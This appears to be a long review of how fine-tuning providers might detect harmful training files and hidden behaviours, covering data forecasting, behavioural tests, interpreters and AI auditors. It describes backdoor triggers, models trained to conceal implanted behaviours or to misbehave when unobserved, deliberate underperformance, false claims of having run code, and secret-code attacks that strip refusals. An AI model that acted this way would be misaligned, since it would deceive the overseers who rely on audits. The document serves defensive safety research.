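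The 72 percent figure may also be somewhat too high. The researchers counted any statistically significant increase over the untrained model, and later found that ordinary training data can cause such an increase for some behaviours. For the updated collection, they trained 40 models on random rows of ordinary data and required each dataset to have a clearly larger effect than the random rows did.

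### Using the model's internal activity

Before training, a provider can run a customer's file through its own model and examine the hidden states, which are lists of numbers that each layer produces to represent the text so far. These may contain patterns that a person reading the file would miss.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, use hidden states to imitate the effect of training without changing any weights. They call the task Data2Behavior. Their method first runs each of the n training rows through the original model and records the hidden state at the last token. It then averages these states separately for each layer:

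h = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n

Next, the researchers ask the original model test questions, such as what its favourite animal is. While the model processes each question, they add αh to its hidden state a at every layer, where α sets the size of the change. If the model now names pandas more often, the method predicts that training on the file would increase its preference for pandas.

The researchers tried this on three open models with 12 to 32 billion weights. Some datasets were meant to teach a hidden preference, though people and language models had removed any row that seemed related to it. Others contained harmless instructions or code, and for these the researchers measured how often the model gave unsafe answers. The results for Qwen3-14B were mixed.

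| Training data and what the researchers measured | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden preference for pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| Hidden preference for New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |
| Hidden preference for Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| Hidden preference for the UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Harmless instructions about safety: unsafe answers | 40.8% | 47.3% | 41.9% |
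| Other harmless instructions: unsafe answers | 40.8% | 52.1% | 44.9% |
| Secure code: unsafe answers | 40.8% | 45.1% | 47.9% |
| Insecure code: unsafe answers | 40.8% | 44.9% | 45.4% |

The method predicted the right direction in seven of the eight cases. That is better than a keyword search or a reading by GPT-4o, neither of which found anything in the four preference datasets. But the method was completely wrong about New York City, and it predicted only a modest rise for Reagan, whom the model named almost every time after training. It also ranked the four safety datasets badly. The two sets of instructions had the highest predicted rates of unsafe answers but the lowest actual rates after training.

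Even these results are better than a provider could expect, because Wang and colleagues tried values of α between 0 and 8 and reported the best result as the prediction. A provider would have to choose α without knowing the right answer, and a poor choice can ruin the prediction. In one test with the Reagan data, the predicted rate was 17.6 percent with an α of 2 but zero with an α of 3, because the model had started to produce nonsense.

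In that test, the researchers used only four rows, sampled from a file of 8,747, to predict the effect of training on the whole file. At an α of 1, the predicted rate was 15.6 percent with four rows and 16.6 percent with 256. They didn't train a model on just the four rows, which might have had no effect, so the test doesn't show whether the method works for tiny files. Because the method averages the rows, it gives the same prediction for four rows as for thousands of copies of them.

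*Persona Vectors* (2025) describes another way to use hidden states, which looks for one character trait at a time. To build a vector for flattery, for example, a researcher averages the hidden states from answers that flatter the user and subtracts the average from answers that don't. The result, v, is a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to flattery. A training row with hidden state h gets the score h · v, which is high if h points in that direction. The average over all the rows gives a score for the file, which a provider could compare with the score for the original model's own answers to the same prompts.

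Both methods require the provider to choose a behaviour in advance. Data2Behavior needs test questions about it, and a persona vector needs examples of it. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) avoid this requirement for preference data. They split the model's hidden states into many features, each ideally corresponding to a recognisable concept, then test which features differ significantly between better and worse answers. This gives a list of things the model might learn, including some that nobody thought to look for.

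Bhalla and colleagues applied the method to Dolci, a popular public collection, and found that training on it made a model easier to trick into giving harmful answers. But an ordinary fine-tuning file has only one answer per prompt. A provider could use the original model to write answers for comparison, but ten rows would still be very little data for a statistical test.

### Will the behaviour appear at all?

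A provider mainly needs to know whether training will cause a problem, and language models are much worse at predicting this than at choosing from a list of effects. Chen and colleagues built a test of more than 5,000 forecasting questions. Each question specifies a model, a dataset (usually of 1,000 rows) and a type of misbehaviour such as deception or flattery, and asks for the probability that training will clearly increase that misbehaviour. An increase counts as clear only if it is larger than the model's usual change after harmless training.

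The researchers measured accuracy partly by how often a forecaster gave a higher probability to a case where the misbehaviour appeared than to one where it didn't. A random forecaster would score 0.5 and a perfect one 1. The 17 leading models they tested scored between 0.48 and 0.65, and Claude Opus 4.6 did best. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8 percent of the time on a balanced set of yes-or-no cases, slightly worse than a coin flip. Models that forecast how training would affect them scored 0.448.

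GPT-5.6 Sol did far better in the study by Ye and colleagues, probably because the task was easier. Its prompt included the fact that the data had an effect, so it only had to identify which one. A model can detect a reckless tone in a file and still be poor at predicting whether 1,000 such rows are enough to change another model's behaviour.

Chen and colleagues got better forecasts by splitting the problem into steps. A language model first examines the dataset and writes a short report on any pattern that might corrupt a model. A second step scores how strongly the pattern pushes towards the misbehaviour in question, and towards any misbehaviour at all. Logistic regression, a simple statistical formula, combines these two scores with how often this misbehaviour appeared in earlier training runs and how often the model showed it before training. The researchers fitted the formula on 12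 weaker models and tested it on five stronger ones with new datasets.

This system scored 0.801 for ranking and was right in 69.7 percent of the balanced cases. Its probabilities were also reasonably good, with an average squared error of 0.134 (lower is better). The misbehaviour appeared in about 22 percent of the test cases, so always answering "22 percent" would give an error of about 0.17. GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same four numbers, ranked the cases almost as well, but its error of 0.206 was worse than the constant answer's.

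A screening system with 70 percent accuracy would still produce many false alarms. If 1 percent of customers' files would cause a particular side effect, and the system caught 70 percent of those and wrongly flagged 30 percent of the rest, only about 2 percent of the files it flagged would actually cause the side effect. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms, but the system would also miss more of the harmful files.

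The forecasts also cover only answers to multiple-choice questions, which Chen and colleagues used to measure misbehaviour. In one question, a user wants to put all their savings into high-risk investments, and one of the four answers praises the idea. A model that chooses bad answers on such questions might behave differently in conversation.

An experiment with UltraChat, a public collection of conversations, suggests that this matters. The researchers used their forecasts to help a language model remove suspicious rows from 1,000 UltraChat conversations, all of which had passed OpenAI's fine-tuning filter. On the multiple-choice questions, all four models tested misbehaved less when trained on the filtered data than on the unfiltered data. But when an automated auditor held simulated conversations with GPT-4.1, the benefit was within the margin of error. Removing the same number of rows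 at random also gave mixed results, so some of the improvement may come from training on less data.

### What a provider could do with a forecast

A provider that doesn't know which behaviour to look for could run a forecast for every behaviour on a long list, but the false alarms would add up. With 16 behaviours and a 1 percent false positive rate for each, about 15 percent of harmless files would get at least one flag if the errors were independent. The provider would also miss any behaviour left off the list because nobody had thought of it, such as an old-fashioned view of the telegraph.

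The score for a push towards any misbehaviour at all is more promising. It mattered far more than the other three numbers in the formula and had a correlation of 0.79 with the number of different misbehaviours that appeared after training. Chen and colleagues suggest using it to flag datasets that might cause unknown problems, but they have not yet tested this by hiding some misbehaviours from the system. It would presumably work best on files with a visible flaw, such as consistently reckless advice, and worst on files like the one about stew and printers.

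None of these studies measured the effect of training on ten rows. The smallest datasets had about 150 rows, and a forecasting formula fitted to 1,000-row datasets could be badly wrong about a ten-row file. But a provider could fit its own formula, because training on small files is cheap. Chen and colleagues found that their system stopped improving after about 1,000 example cases. Testing one trained model for 16 behaviours produces 16 cases, so 63 small training runs would produce about 1,000. The provider would probably want more runs to cover a wider variety of files.

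Tiny files also make part of the problem easier. A weak tendency spread across thousands of innocent rows is unlikely to show up in ten, and researchers know that the most likely damage from ten rows is a loss of refusals. A provider can therefore start by checking whether the fine-tuned model still refuses harmful requests.

Even from a correct forecast, a provider would learn little about the customer's purpose. If experts can hardly predict a side effect, a customer who uploads the file probably didn't expect it either. The forecast would be most useful to careless customers and victims of tampering, because the provider could warn them before they relied on the model.

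Forecasting saves the most time when training is slow. On Qwen3-14B, Data2Behavior took about 450 seconds of computing time, while training on the full preference datasets took between 1,700 and 2,500 seconds. With ten rows, forecasting would save almost no training time, and the provider would have to ask the model the same test questions either way. The provider might as well train the model and test it directly, using any forecast to decide which behaviours to test first.

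## What does testing the trained model catch?

A behavioural check needs a fixed set of prompts, a judge (usually another language model) that marks each answer as acceptable or harmful, and a threshold for the share of harmful answers. A provider could build one from the 330 harmful requests that Qi and colleagues used, with GPT-4 as the judge.

The provider should also send the same prompts to the model as it was before fine-tuning. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-14B gave unsafe answers 40.8 percent of the time before any fine-tuning, so a 10 percent threshold would probably have blocked every customer's version, whatever the data. Using the same prompts also makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose the original model fails on 6 of the 330 prompts and the tuned model fails on 12. That difference could easily be chance if each model received different prompts, but with the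 same prompts the provider can check whether the 12 include the original 6. If they do, six prompts changed from pass to fail and none changed the other way. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split that uneven would occur only about 3 percent of the time.

A behavioural check can catch accidental damage that data screening misses, because it measures the effect of training and doesn't depend on finding a fault in the data. The 100 harmless Alpaca examples that Guo and colleagues used would pass any reasonable screening. But the model trained on them gave unsafe answers to 75.4 percent of the harmful requests, so a check using ten of those requests, picked at random, would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of getting only safe answers.

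The prompts still have to cover the right subjects, so OpenAI's 13 categories should catch more than Microsoft's four.

### What a clean result means

Rare behaviour is harder to catch. If a model misbehaves on a share p of prompts, a test of n randomly chosen prompts has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of missing the behaviour. If the behaviour appears on 0.5 percent of prompts, a 330-prompt test has about a 19 percent chance of missing it (0.995³³⁰). Reducing that chance to 1 percent would take 919 prompts.

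The same formula gives an upper bound on the failure rate of a model that passes every prompt. If the true failure rate were 0.9 percent, a test of 330 prompts would still find no failures about 5 percent of the time, so zero failures leave a 95 percent upper bound of about 0.9 percent. This bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of prompts. At a 0.9 percent failure rate, a model that answered a million prompts a month would give 9,000 bad answers.

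The bound for any one kind of misuse is much looser. The 330 requests include only 30 for each of the 11 kinds, and zero failures in 30 gives an upper bound of 9.5 percent on the failure rate.

Judges also make mistakes. Suppose the judge always recognises a harmful answer but wrongly marks 1 percent of good answers as harmful. A faultless model would then get about three bad marks in 330, and a provider that allowed none would reject 96 percent of faultless models. Blocking only models with ten or more bad marks would cut wrongful rejections to about 1 in 500. But the model that misbehaves on 0.5 percent of prompts would then pass about 97 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent when the judge makes no mistakes and no bad marks are allowed.

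### Behaviour that needs a trigger

These figures apply to real use only if the test prompts are a random sample of what users will send. Suppose a certain product code is a trigger, so that the model misbehaves on every prompt that contains it and on no others. If the fixed test set doesn't include the code, the test will find no failures, even with a hundred times as many prompts of the same kind. The 0.9 percent bound is still correct for prompts like the ones in the test, but it doesn't apply to prompts that contain the code, where the failure rate is 100 percent.

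Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, built thousands of models with hidden triggers for research. Each was meant to work a particular topic, such as basketball, into its answer when a message began with "Your SEP code is" and the right three digits, and to behave normally otherwise. A tester who knew the wording could try all 1,000 combinations, but would be very unlikely to guess the wording without a hint.

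More inventive questioning doesn't necessarily help. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained five versions of Qwen3-8B to misbehave only when their standing instructions indicated that nobody would review the answers. They then tried ten kinds of elicitation, or prompts designed to bring out a model's behaviour. Some supplied the beginning of the answer, and others addressed the model as a different character. Across 100 answers per model for each method, the five models showed their hidden behaviour no more often than five well-behaved controls.

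### Can an AI investigator find hidden behaviour?

A good investigator would follow up on anything odd instead of working through a fixed list. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how well an AI agent can do this. They implanted 14 hidden behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, each in four versions, which made 56 models. The behaviours include constant flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic.

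The four versions differ in how the researchers trained them. To implant a behaviour, they fine-tuned the model on either 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour, or 40,000 documents describing a fictional AI system that had it. When asked about the behaviour, the resulting models often gave answers that revealed it, so the researchers trained them not to. They used either examples of answers that didn't reveal the behaviour or a stronger method called KTO, which also penalises answers that do.

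The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It questioned each model at length and then listed ten guesses. The researchers counted a run as a success if any guess was right. They ran the investigator 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools.

| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| The model's continuations of many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
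| Many user messages written by the model | 53.2% |
| Many answers with the opening words supplied | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations run by another auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Answers from a model steered towards honesty | 22.3% |

For the three most successful tools, a second AI model wrote a wide variety of inputs. When the investigator had to write its own inputs, the same techniques scored between 34.5 and 35.0 percent, no better than ordinary chat. The investigator never tried text continuation in two-thirds of the runs that offered it without the second model's help. The honesty tool did harm because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on those false leads.

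These tools can sometimes uncover a trigger. One model was kind only to Anthropic researchers, and the investigator rarely discovered this through ordinary chat. But when the model had to write the user's side of a conversation, it produced users who mentioned working at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated staff from different companies and identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two versions of the model.

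The tools' success depended heavily on how the model was trained. Averaged over the tools, the success rate was 51.3 percent for models trained on documents with the milder training against admitting the behaviour, and 22.2 percent for models trained on conversations with KTO. On the latter group, which was the hardest, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Text continuation, the best tool overall, succeeded more than 80 percent of the time on models trained on documents. Training on conversations made the behaviour harder to find, and a typical customer's file looks more like those conversations because it consists of prompts and responses.

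Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity helped only with the easiest group, raising the average from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. With the KTO models, they made the investigator slightly worse.

None of these figures is the detection rate a provider needs, because all 56 models had something to find and the investigator could make nine wrong guesses and still succeed. Sheshadri and colleagues also didn't measure how often it would flag a harmless model. A stronger investigator would probably find more, though.

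### Training a model slightly further

Kane and colleagues developed limited-parameter fine-tuning to find a hidden behaviour without knowing its trigger. The tester trains a copy of the suspect model on a few hundred blatant examples of the behaviour, with no trigger in them, and allows only a small, randomly chosen share of the weights to change, typically 3 to 25 percent of those in an adapter. If the model already misbehaves in some hidden context, a little training should be enough to make it do so everywhere, whereas a model without the behaviour has to learn it from scratch, which is difficult when so few weights can change.

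A judge scores how strongly the model shows the behaviour after training a share p of the weights, and the tester compares this with the result of training all of them:

R = score with share p ÷ score with all the weights

An R close to 1 means that the model learned the behaviour easily. The choice of p matters because no model learns anything with too few weights, and every model learns the behaviour with all of them.

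The score also needs a baseline, because some behaviours are easy for any model to learn. One option is a control model, which is similar to the suspect model but has no known hidden behaviour. The other is a control dataset, which teaches the suspect model a behaviour that nobody suspects it of having.

The method worked on the five Qwen3-8B models that ordinary elicitation had failed to expose. After the researchers trained 5 percent of the weights on 450 examples, each model showed its hidden behaviour more strongly than its control. They then trained each of the five on every behaviour in turn, without controls. Four recovered nearly all of their own hidden behaviour but not the other behaviours. The exception was a model that had learned to leave long tasks unfinished.

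Kane and colleagues also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the original Qwen3-14B, using examples that were related to the hidden behaviour but not direct instances of it. For a model sceptical of AI regulation, for instance, the examples dismissed internal safety checks and called for rapid deployment. But these were favourable cases, because the researchers had selected models that showed their behaviour clearly.

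Some of the evidence comes from behaviour that nobody implanted on purpose. Google's Gemma 3 27B tends to write as if distressed, but only after several turns of conversation, so a test made of single prompts could miss it. With 15 to 25 percent of the adapter's weights, the behaviour appeared in Gemma but not in two control models. Qwen3.6-35B sometimes falsely claims to have run code. With 5 percent of the weights, its R was 0.64 for these false claims and 0.00 for both lashing out at users and recommending hard drugs. An earlier large search had found prompts that made it falsely claim to have run code, but none that produced the other two behaviours.

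Unlike most auditors, a provider always has the original model to use as a control. But it would have to guess which behaviour to look for, and a positive result wouldn't reveal the trigger. The method is probably also a poor way to test for lost refusals, because healthy models lose their refusals so easily that one might react almost as quickly as a damaged model.

Cost is another obstacle. Each run on a Qwen3-8B model took about 18 minutes on one H100, a powerful data-centre chip. Testing five behaviours three times each would take about four and a half hours, for a fine-tuning job that may have earned the provider 20 cents. Kane and colleagues haven't measured the method's false positive or detection rates, so it is too early to block a customer based on its results.

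### Reading the change in the weights

The provider can inspect the adapter instead of relying on the model's behaviour. The adapter records exactly what training changed, but as a long list of numbers.

Goel and colleagues found a way to turn such lists into words. They fine-tuned thousands of copies of a model, each on a known topic, and then trained one extra adapter to act as an interpreter. With the interpreter attached, each copy should correctly answer the question "What topic were you trained on?" If W is the original weights, Dᵢ the change in copy i, and T the interpreter, training minimises the average of

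−log P(correct description of copy i | question), using the weights W + Dᵢ + T

This is the ordinary fine-tuning formula, except that the underlying model changes from one example to the next. T has to work with all of these models, so it can't just memorise one answer.

The researchers trained the interpreter on 4,660 of the models with SEP codes and tested it on another 100, whose topics it had not seen. For Qwen3-4B, its answers averaged 4.76 out of 5 without the trigger. Asking the models about their training scored 1.21, and guessing from their answers to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38.

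The interpreter could not recover the triggers themselves. An interpreter trained to report the three digits was wrong on all 100 test models, and the same happened with four other base models. A provider using this method might therefore learn that a model has a hidden behavior related to basketball without learning what triggers it.

An interpreter may also fail on kinds of training it hasn't seen before. Goel and colleagues trained another interpreter to recover the headline behind a set of news stories, and it scored 4.22 for Qwen3-4B. But the topic interpreter scored only 1.25 on the news models, and the news interpreter scored only 1.22 on the topic models.

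Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, got broader results by training an interpreter for Llama 3.3 70B on hundreds of models with six kinds of behaviour. They also trained it to favour accurate descriptions over plausible inventions. The AuditBench investigator succeeded 59 percent of the time with this tool. They report 53 percent for the next-best tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0 percent for text continuation, so the lead may be very small. The interpreter was also tested on nine models that had learned to comply with harmful requests through training on files meant to look innocuous, and it recognised seven of them at least once.

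False alarms are a serious weakness. The interpreter often attributes one of the behaviours it learned to describe to a model that has none of them. In one test, Shenoy and colleagues applied an interpreter to two models that deliberately underperform. It described some kind of deliberate underperformance in 33.0 percent of its answers about them, and in 15.8 percent of its answers about other misbehaving models. Such an answer is therefore only about twice as likely for a model that deliberately underperforms as for one that misbehaves in another way. If 1 in 1,000 models deliberately underperformed, one such answer would raise the probability that a given model does so to about 1 in 480.

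### Reading the change in internal activity

Another approach is to run the same text through the original and tuned models and compare their hidden states. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, used 10,000 pieces of ordinary text that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. For each of the first five tokens, they took the hidden state in a middle layer of each model and calculated

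δ = average of (tuned model's state − original model's state)

Researchers identified the words that most resembled δ, the change that fine-tuning made to the model's hidden states. They also added a multiple of δ to the tuned model's hidden states as it wrote, which exaggerated the effects of the training. With this addition, a model trained on false baking tips answered a request for a joke with something like a cake recipe.

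The method even worked on a model trained on number sequences. Qwen2.5-7B had acquired a preference for cats from lists of numbers that had no visible connection to cats. Its δ pointed to words such as "cat" and "kitty", and an AI investigator given these results correctly identified the preference.

In all, the researchers tested 33 fine-tuned models with between 1 and 32 billion weights. An investigator that had these results and could send five prompts identified the general aim of the training for 91 percent of the models, compared with 39 percent for an investigator that could send 50 prompts but didn't have the results. The first investigator got most of the details right for 30 percent of the models, and the second did so for 1 percent.

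Minder and colleagues think that these traces are a form of overfitting. If every row in a file is about baking, the model can reduce its errors by making baking-related words more likely whatever the prompt is about. When they removed this tendency from three models, all three became worse at predicting their fine-tuning data. Two became better at predicting ordinary text, as expected if the traces are overfitting, and the third became slightly worse.

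### Are small, narrow fine-tunes easier to read?

The subject of a fine-tune is easier to identify from the trained model when the training data is narrow. When Minder and colleagues mixed the training documents with an equal amount of ordinary web text, the investigator could no longer reliably identify even the general subject. They found little or no trace of the broad training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot. Training models to interpret medical, food or satellite images left clearer but still faint traces, which sometimes revealed the purpose of the training.

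A small training file doesn't make it easier to tell what a model has learned. With fewer training documents, the traces in Qwen3-1.7B became weaker, though the model also learned the false facts less well. That experiment started from 40,000 documents, so it is a poor guide to files of 10 or 50 rows. The training sets for Goel and colleagues' news models were closer in size, at only 100 stories each. The interpreter could still recover the headline, but it had been trained on thousands of models made in the same way. A ten-row file is usually narrow, which should help, but it may change the model too little to leave a clear trace.

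Recovering the subject of the training data would not tell the provider much, because the provider already has the file. A model trained on photographs or descriptions of handbags should show signs of handbags. Reading a model's internals is most useful when the result of training doesn't match the data, such as when training on number lists produces a preference for cats, or training on investment advice makes a model recommend risks in other areas.

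### Would these tools work on customers' models?

Hidden behaviour could be easier or harder to detect in customers' models than in test models. AuditBench warns that its models may be unusually easy to audit, because each has a single behaviour implanted by narrow training. But the models were also trained not to admit to that behaviour. The maker of a maths tutor would have no reason to train it to hide a fault, so a few simple questions might reveal an accidental one.

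The closest evidence on ordinary fine-tuning comes from *WaXup*, a Google DeepMind paper (Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé, 2026). The researchers trained an interpreter to describe the task a model had been fine-tuned for, using models fine-tuned for 987 language tasks, such as translating Gujarati into Marathi. They created extra training models with little compute by averaging the weights of two existing ones. On 90 new models, the interpreter's descriptions scored between about 4.2 and 4.8 out of 5, depending on the size of the adapters. However, the interpreter had already been trained on another model for each of those 90 tasks, so the researchers didn't test whether it could describe an unfamiliar task.

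The same technique worked much less well on hidden behaviour. On AuditBench models based on Qwen3-14B, Boëlle and colleagues used it to raise the share of answers that correctly described the behaviour by 4.7 percentage points, a relative increase of 31 percent. That implies a rise from about 15 percent to about 20 percent, so about four in five answers still did not describe the behaviour correctly.

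Testing a model with a few hundred ordinary prompts takes little compute and can show whether it has stopped refusing harmful requests, the main danger with a ten-row file. The more elaborate tools are worth trying when a provider has a specific reason to suspect a trigger or a hidden behaviour. Before using one of these tools for routine checks, a provider would need to run it on many harmless customers' models and count the false alarms.

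## Does reading the data or testing the model work better?

A tester who doesn't know a trigger will rarely find it by chance, but the trigger will often be in the customer's training file. Egler and colleagues (2025) therefore gave one AI auditor both the file and the trained model, and measured how much each helped on the same fine-tuning jobs. Their study is the most direct comparison so far of data screening and behavioural checks.

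### One auditor, six tools

The researchers trained 13 models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. For the eight harmful models, they copied methods from earlier studies, using data that included Qi and colleagues' ten examples without explicit harm, the same ten mixed into 990 harmless ones, insecure code with and without a trigger, number lists written by a misaligned model, and conversations in secret codes. They trained the five harmless models on Alpaca's everyday instructions, HelpSteer's helpful answers, protein sequences paired with related diseases, texts in Kashmiri, and insecure code for educational purposes. The harmful files ranged from 10 rows to more than 20,000, and the harmless ones from 1,000 to about 10,000.

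The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model with no special training for the job. It had up to six tools. It could read the file one row at a time, get a summary of the whole file from a smaller model, or send the same question to the original and fine-tuned models. It could also run a standard test of the 330 harmful requests that Qi and colleagues used, or a tailored version that put those requests in the form the training file suggested, for example by placing them after a suspected trigger. The last tool ran Python code, mostly to encode and decode messages.

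At the end of each audit, the auditor gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10. The researchers ran 20 audits of every model with each set of tools, so each set had 160 audits of harmful models and 100 of harmless ones. A provider using this system would flag every job that scored at or above some threshold. A lower threshold catches more harmful jobs but also flags more harmless ones, so the researchers compared detection rates at fixed false positive rates.

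They also calculated the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which summarises performance over all thresholds. It is the chance that a harmful audit outscores a harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| What the auditor could use | Detection at 0% false positives | At 1% | At 5% | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% | 0.761 |
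| Questions to the models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% | 0.563 |
| Rows of the file | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% | 0.849 |
| Rows and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% | 0.788 |
| Rows, questions, standard test | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% | 0.849 |
| Rows, questions, tailored test | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% | 0.865 |
| Rows, questions, file summary | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% | 0.833 |
| Rows, questions, tailored test, file summary | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% | 0.811 |
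| All six tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% | 0.811 |

If a provider could use only one method, reading the data would be the better choice. At a 1 percent false positive rate, it caught 23.1 percent of the harmful jobs, only slightly more than the standard test's 19.4 percent, but its lead was larger at a 5 percent false positive rate and in AUROC. Questioning the models without seeing the file was barely better than guessing. All three methods missed more than three quarters of the harmful jobs at the 1 percent rate, and the better results all came from combining the file with tests of the model.

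### Using the file to choose the questions

Many of the harmful models behaved well until the auditor prompted them in the way their training data suggested. The researchers quote one report on each model, and five of these reports give the share of harmful answers with and without such prompts.

| Training data | Rows | Ordinary prompts | Prompts that match the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten examples without explicit harm | 10 | 10% | 84% |
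| The same ten among 990 harmless rows | 1,000 | 2.3% | 51% |
| Insecure code with a trigger | 12,000 | 6.3% | 40.3% |
| Conversations in a secret code | 20,317 | 14.3% | 34.7% |
| Harmless answers that all follow one odd standing instruction | 1,000 | 0.7% | 31.3% |

On ordinary prompts, the five harmless models gave harmful answers 1.7 to 7.3 percent of the time. A provider that blocked any model above 8 percent would have passed all five and at least four of the eight harmful ones. The model trained on the mixed file of 1,000 rows would have looked safer than the one trained on Alpaca.

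The file was mainly useful as a guide to testing. The cleanest evidence for this is the difference between the standard and tailored tests, which used the same 330 requests. In both cases, the auditor could also read rows and question the models. At zero false positives, the auditor caught 1.9 percent of the harmful jobs with the standard test and 45.3 percent with the tailored one. A strange phrase that appears in half the rows proves little by itself, but an auditor can take a minute to put it in front of a dangerous request and see whether the model still refuses.

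### Why extra tools sometimes hurt

When the auditor could question the models as well as read the file, its detection rate at a 1 percent false positive rate fell slightly, from 23.1 to 20.3 percent, and its AUROC fell from 0.849 to 0.788. Egler and colleagues found that extra tools raised the scores of harmful jobs but also those of some harmless ones. A persistent auditor can find a weakness in almost any model. In one audit, it used a simple letter code to ask for ways to destroy property. The original model decoded the message and refused, while the model trained on harmless Alpaca data answered with a list.

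Extra material can also distract an auditor. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) tested this with Petri, a program that audits models through simulated conversations. Petri's auditor sometimes brought out less bad behaviour when given a codebase, and giving it transcripts of the model's earlier behaviour had no convincing benefit.

The largest jump in the first table, from 4.2 to 56.2 percent after the auditor gained the ability to run code, is probably due to where the scoring threshold happened to fall. With all six tools, the researchers set the threshold at 9. The auditor scored 90 of the 160 harmful audits at least that high, along with one of the 100 harmless ones. If a second harmless audit had scored 9, the false alarm rate would have exceeded the 1 percent limit, and the researchers would have had to raise the threshold to 10. Only about 10 harmful audits scored that high, so the detection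 rate would have been far below 56.2 percent. Something like this seems to have happened in the row above, where the detection rate was 4.2 percent at a 1 percent limit and 59.5 percent at a 5 percent limit.

The results are steadier at a 5 percent false alarm rate. The four sets of tools that combined reading the file with either test caught between 57.6 and 60.1 percent of harmful jobs, compared with 43.1 percent for reading rows alone and 29.4 percent for the standard test alone. These results are a fairer measure of how much the combination helps, although a provider with few harmful customers could not tolerate so many false alarms.

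### Pooling ten audits

Audits of the same model often gave different scores, partly because an auditor can fixate on the rows it reads first. Egler and colleagues tried to correct for this by running ten audits of a job and giving the final assessments to another copy of the auditor. This lead auditor could read the full transcripts and investigate further before giving its own score, which was the only one that counted.

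The pooled system, using only the file's rows and questions to the models, caught 49.4 percent of the harmful jobs with no false alarms. A single audit with the same tools caught 5.6 percent, also with no false alarms. Pooling therefore helped about as much as the tailored test, without any new tools. At a 5 percent false positive rate the gain was smaller, from 40.4 to 55.8 percent, so much of the benefit seems to come from discarding occasional outlier scores for harmless jobs.

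Pooling can't help with a blind spot that all ten audits share. The pooled system wrongly flagged none of the five harmless models, but it could still make mistakes on others. Even if the researchers again ran 100 audits of harmless models and saw no false positives, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 percent.

### Which harmful jobs were hardest to catch

With all six tools and a threshold of 9, the auditor caught each of the eight kinds of harmful job at least some of the time, but some were much easier to catch than others. The insecure code with a trigger received some of the highest average scores. Egler and colleagues suspect that Claude had learned about models trained on such code from research papers in its training data. If so, the auditor may do worse on unpublished methods.

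Harmful rows in a large file were easy to miss. An auditor that reads 20 random rows out of 1,000 has about an 18 percent chance of seeing at least one of ten harmful ones. The summary tool largely solved this, since it covered every row and could quote suspicious ones in full for the auditor to use as prompts. For the files written in secret codes, the auditor worked out the code from a few rows and then wrote its own questions in it. It did this more reliably with the simpler of the two codes.

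The number lists were the hardest to detect. The rows contain nothing suspicious, and on the standard test the tuned model gave harmful answers 4.3 percent of the time, slightly less than the original model's 5.3 percent. When the auditor did give this job a high score, it was often because it mistook the repeated instruction to reply only with numbers for an attempt to get past the model's safeguards. A provider that acted on such a score would have blocked the right job by luck, and might block a harmless file of number puzzles for the same reason.

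The 56.2 percent figure weights the eight kinds equally, but customers who mean harm won't use them equally often. One who knew the results would choose a kind that the auditor usually misses. On the other hand, few are likely to have a misaligned model to write number lists for them.

### How far to trust the comparison

The false positive rates rest on only five harmless models, so one more could have changed them substantially. If the researchers had added a sixth, and the auditor had given it a 9 in all 20 audits, the false positive rate would have risen from 1 to 17.5 percent. Such scores are plausible, because the auditor gave the protein data high scores after it judged that the data taught the model false medical information.

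However, the researchers deliberately included difficult harmless cases. A file of polite customer-service replies would probably cause fewer false alarms than Kashmiri texts or insecure code, so the false-alarm rate for ordinary customers could be below 1 percent.

The researchers also made the harmful jobs difficult to detect by choosing ones that could pass a provider's existing checks. OpenAI's public moderation classifier flagged nothing in most of the harmful files. The two exceptions contained rows taken from HelpSteer, where the classifier flags 10.75 percent of rows. One of the flagged rows contains a question about what death is. In the mixed file, the classifier flagged none of the ten harmful rows, so a provider that deleted every flagged row would have removed only harmless material.

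The 56.2 percent is therefore a detection rate for jobs that get past moderation. A provider would run both checks, so its overall rate should be higher. For example, if a moderation classifier stopped half of all harmful files and the auditor caught 56.2 percent of the rest, the two together would catch 78 percent.

Some of the high scores for harmless jobs were also partly justified. The model trained on Kashmiri texts sometimes tried to answer dangerous requests in Kashmiri, although its answers were mostly gibberish. The protein model answered some dangerous biology questions that the original model had refused. The auditor reported that the model trained on educational insecure code wrote insecure code for people who had asked for an ordinary web form, and didn't warn them. The study counts a high enough score for any of these models as a false positive because nobody meant harm, but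 a customer, or a provider deciding whether to release the model, might consider it a correct warning.

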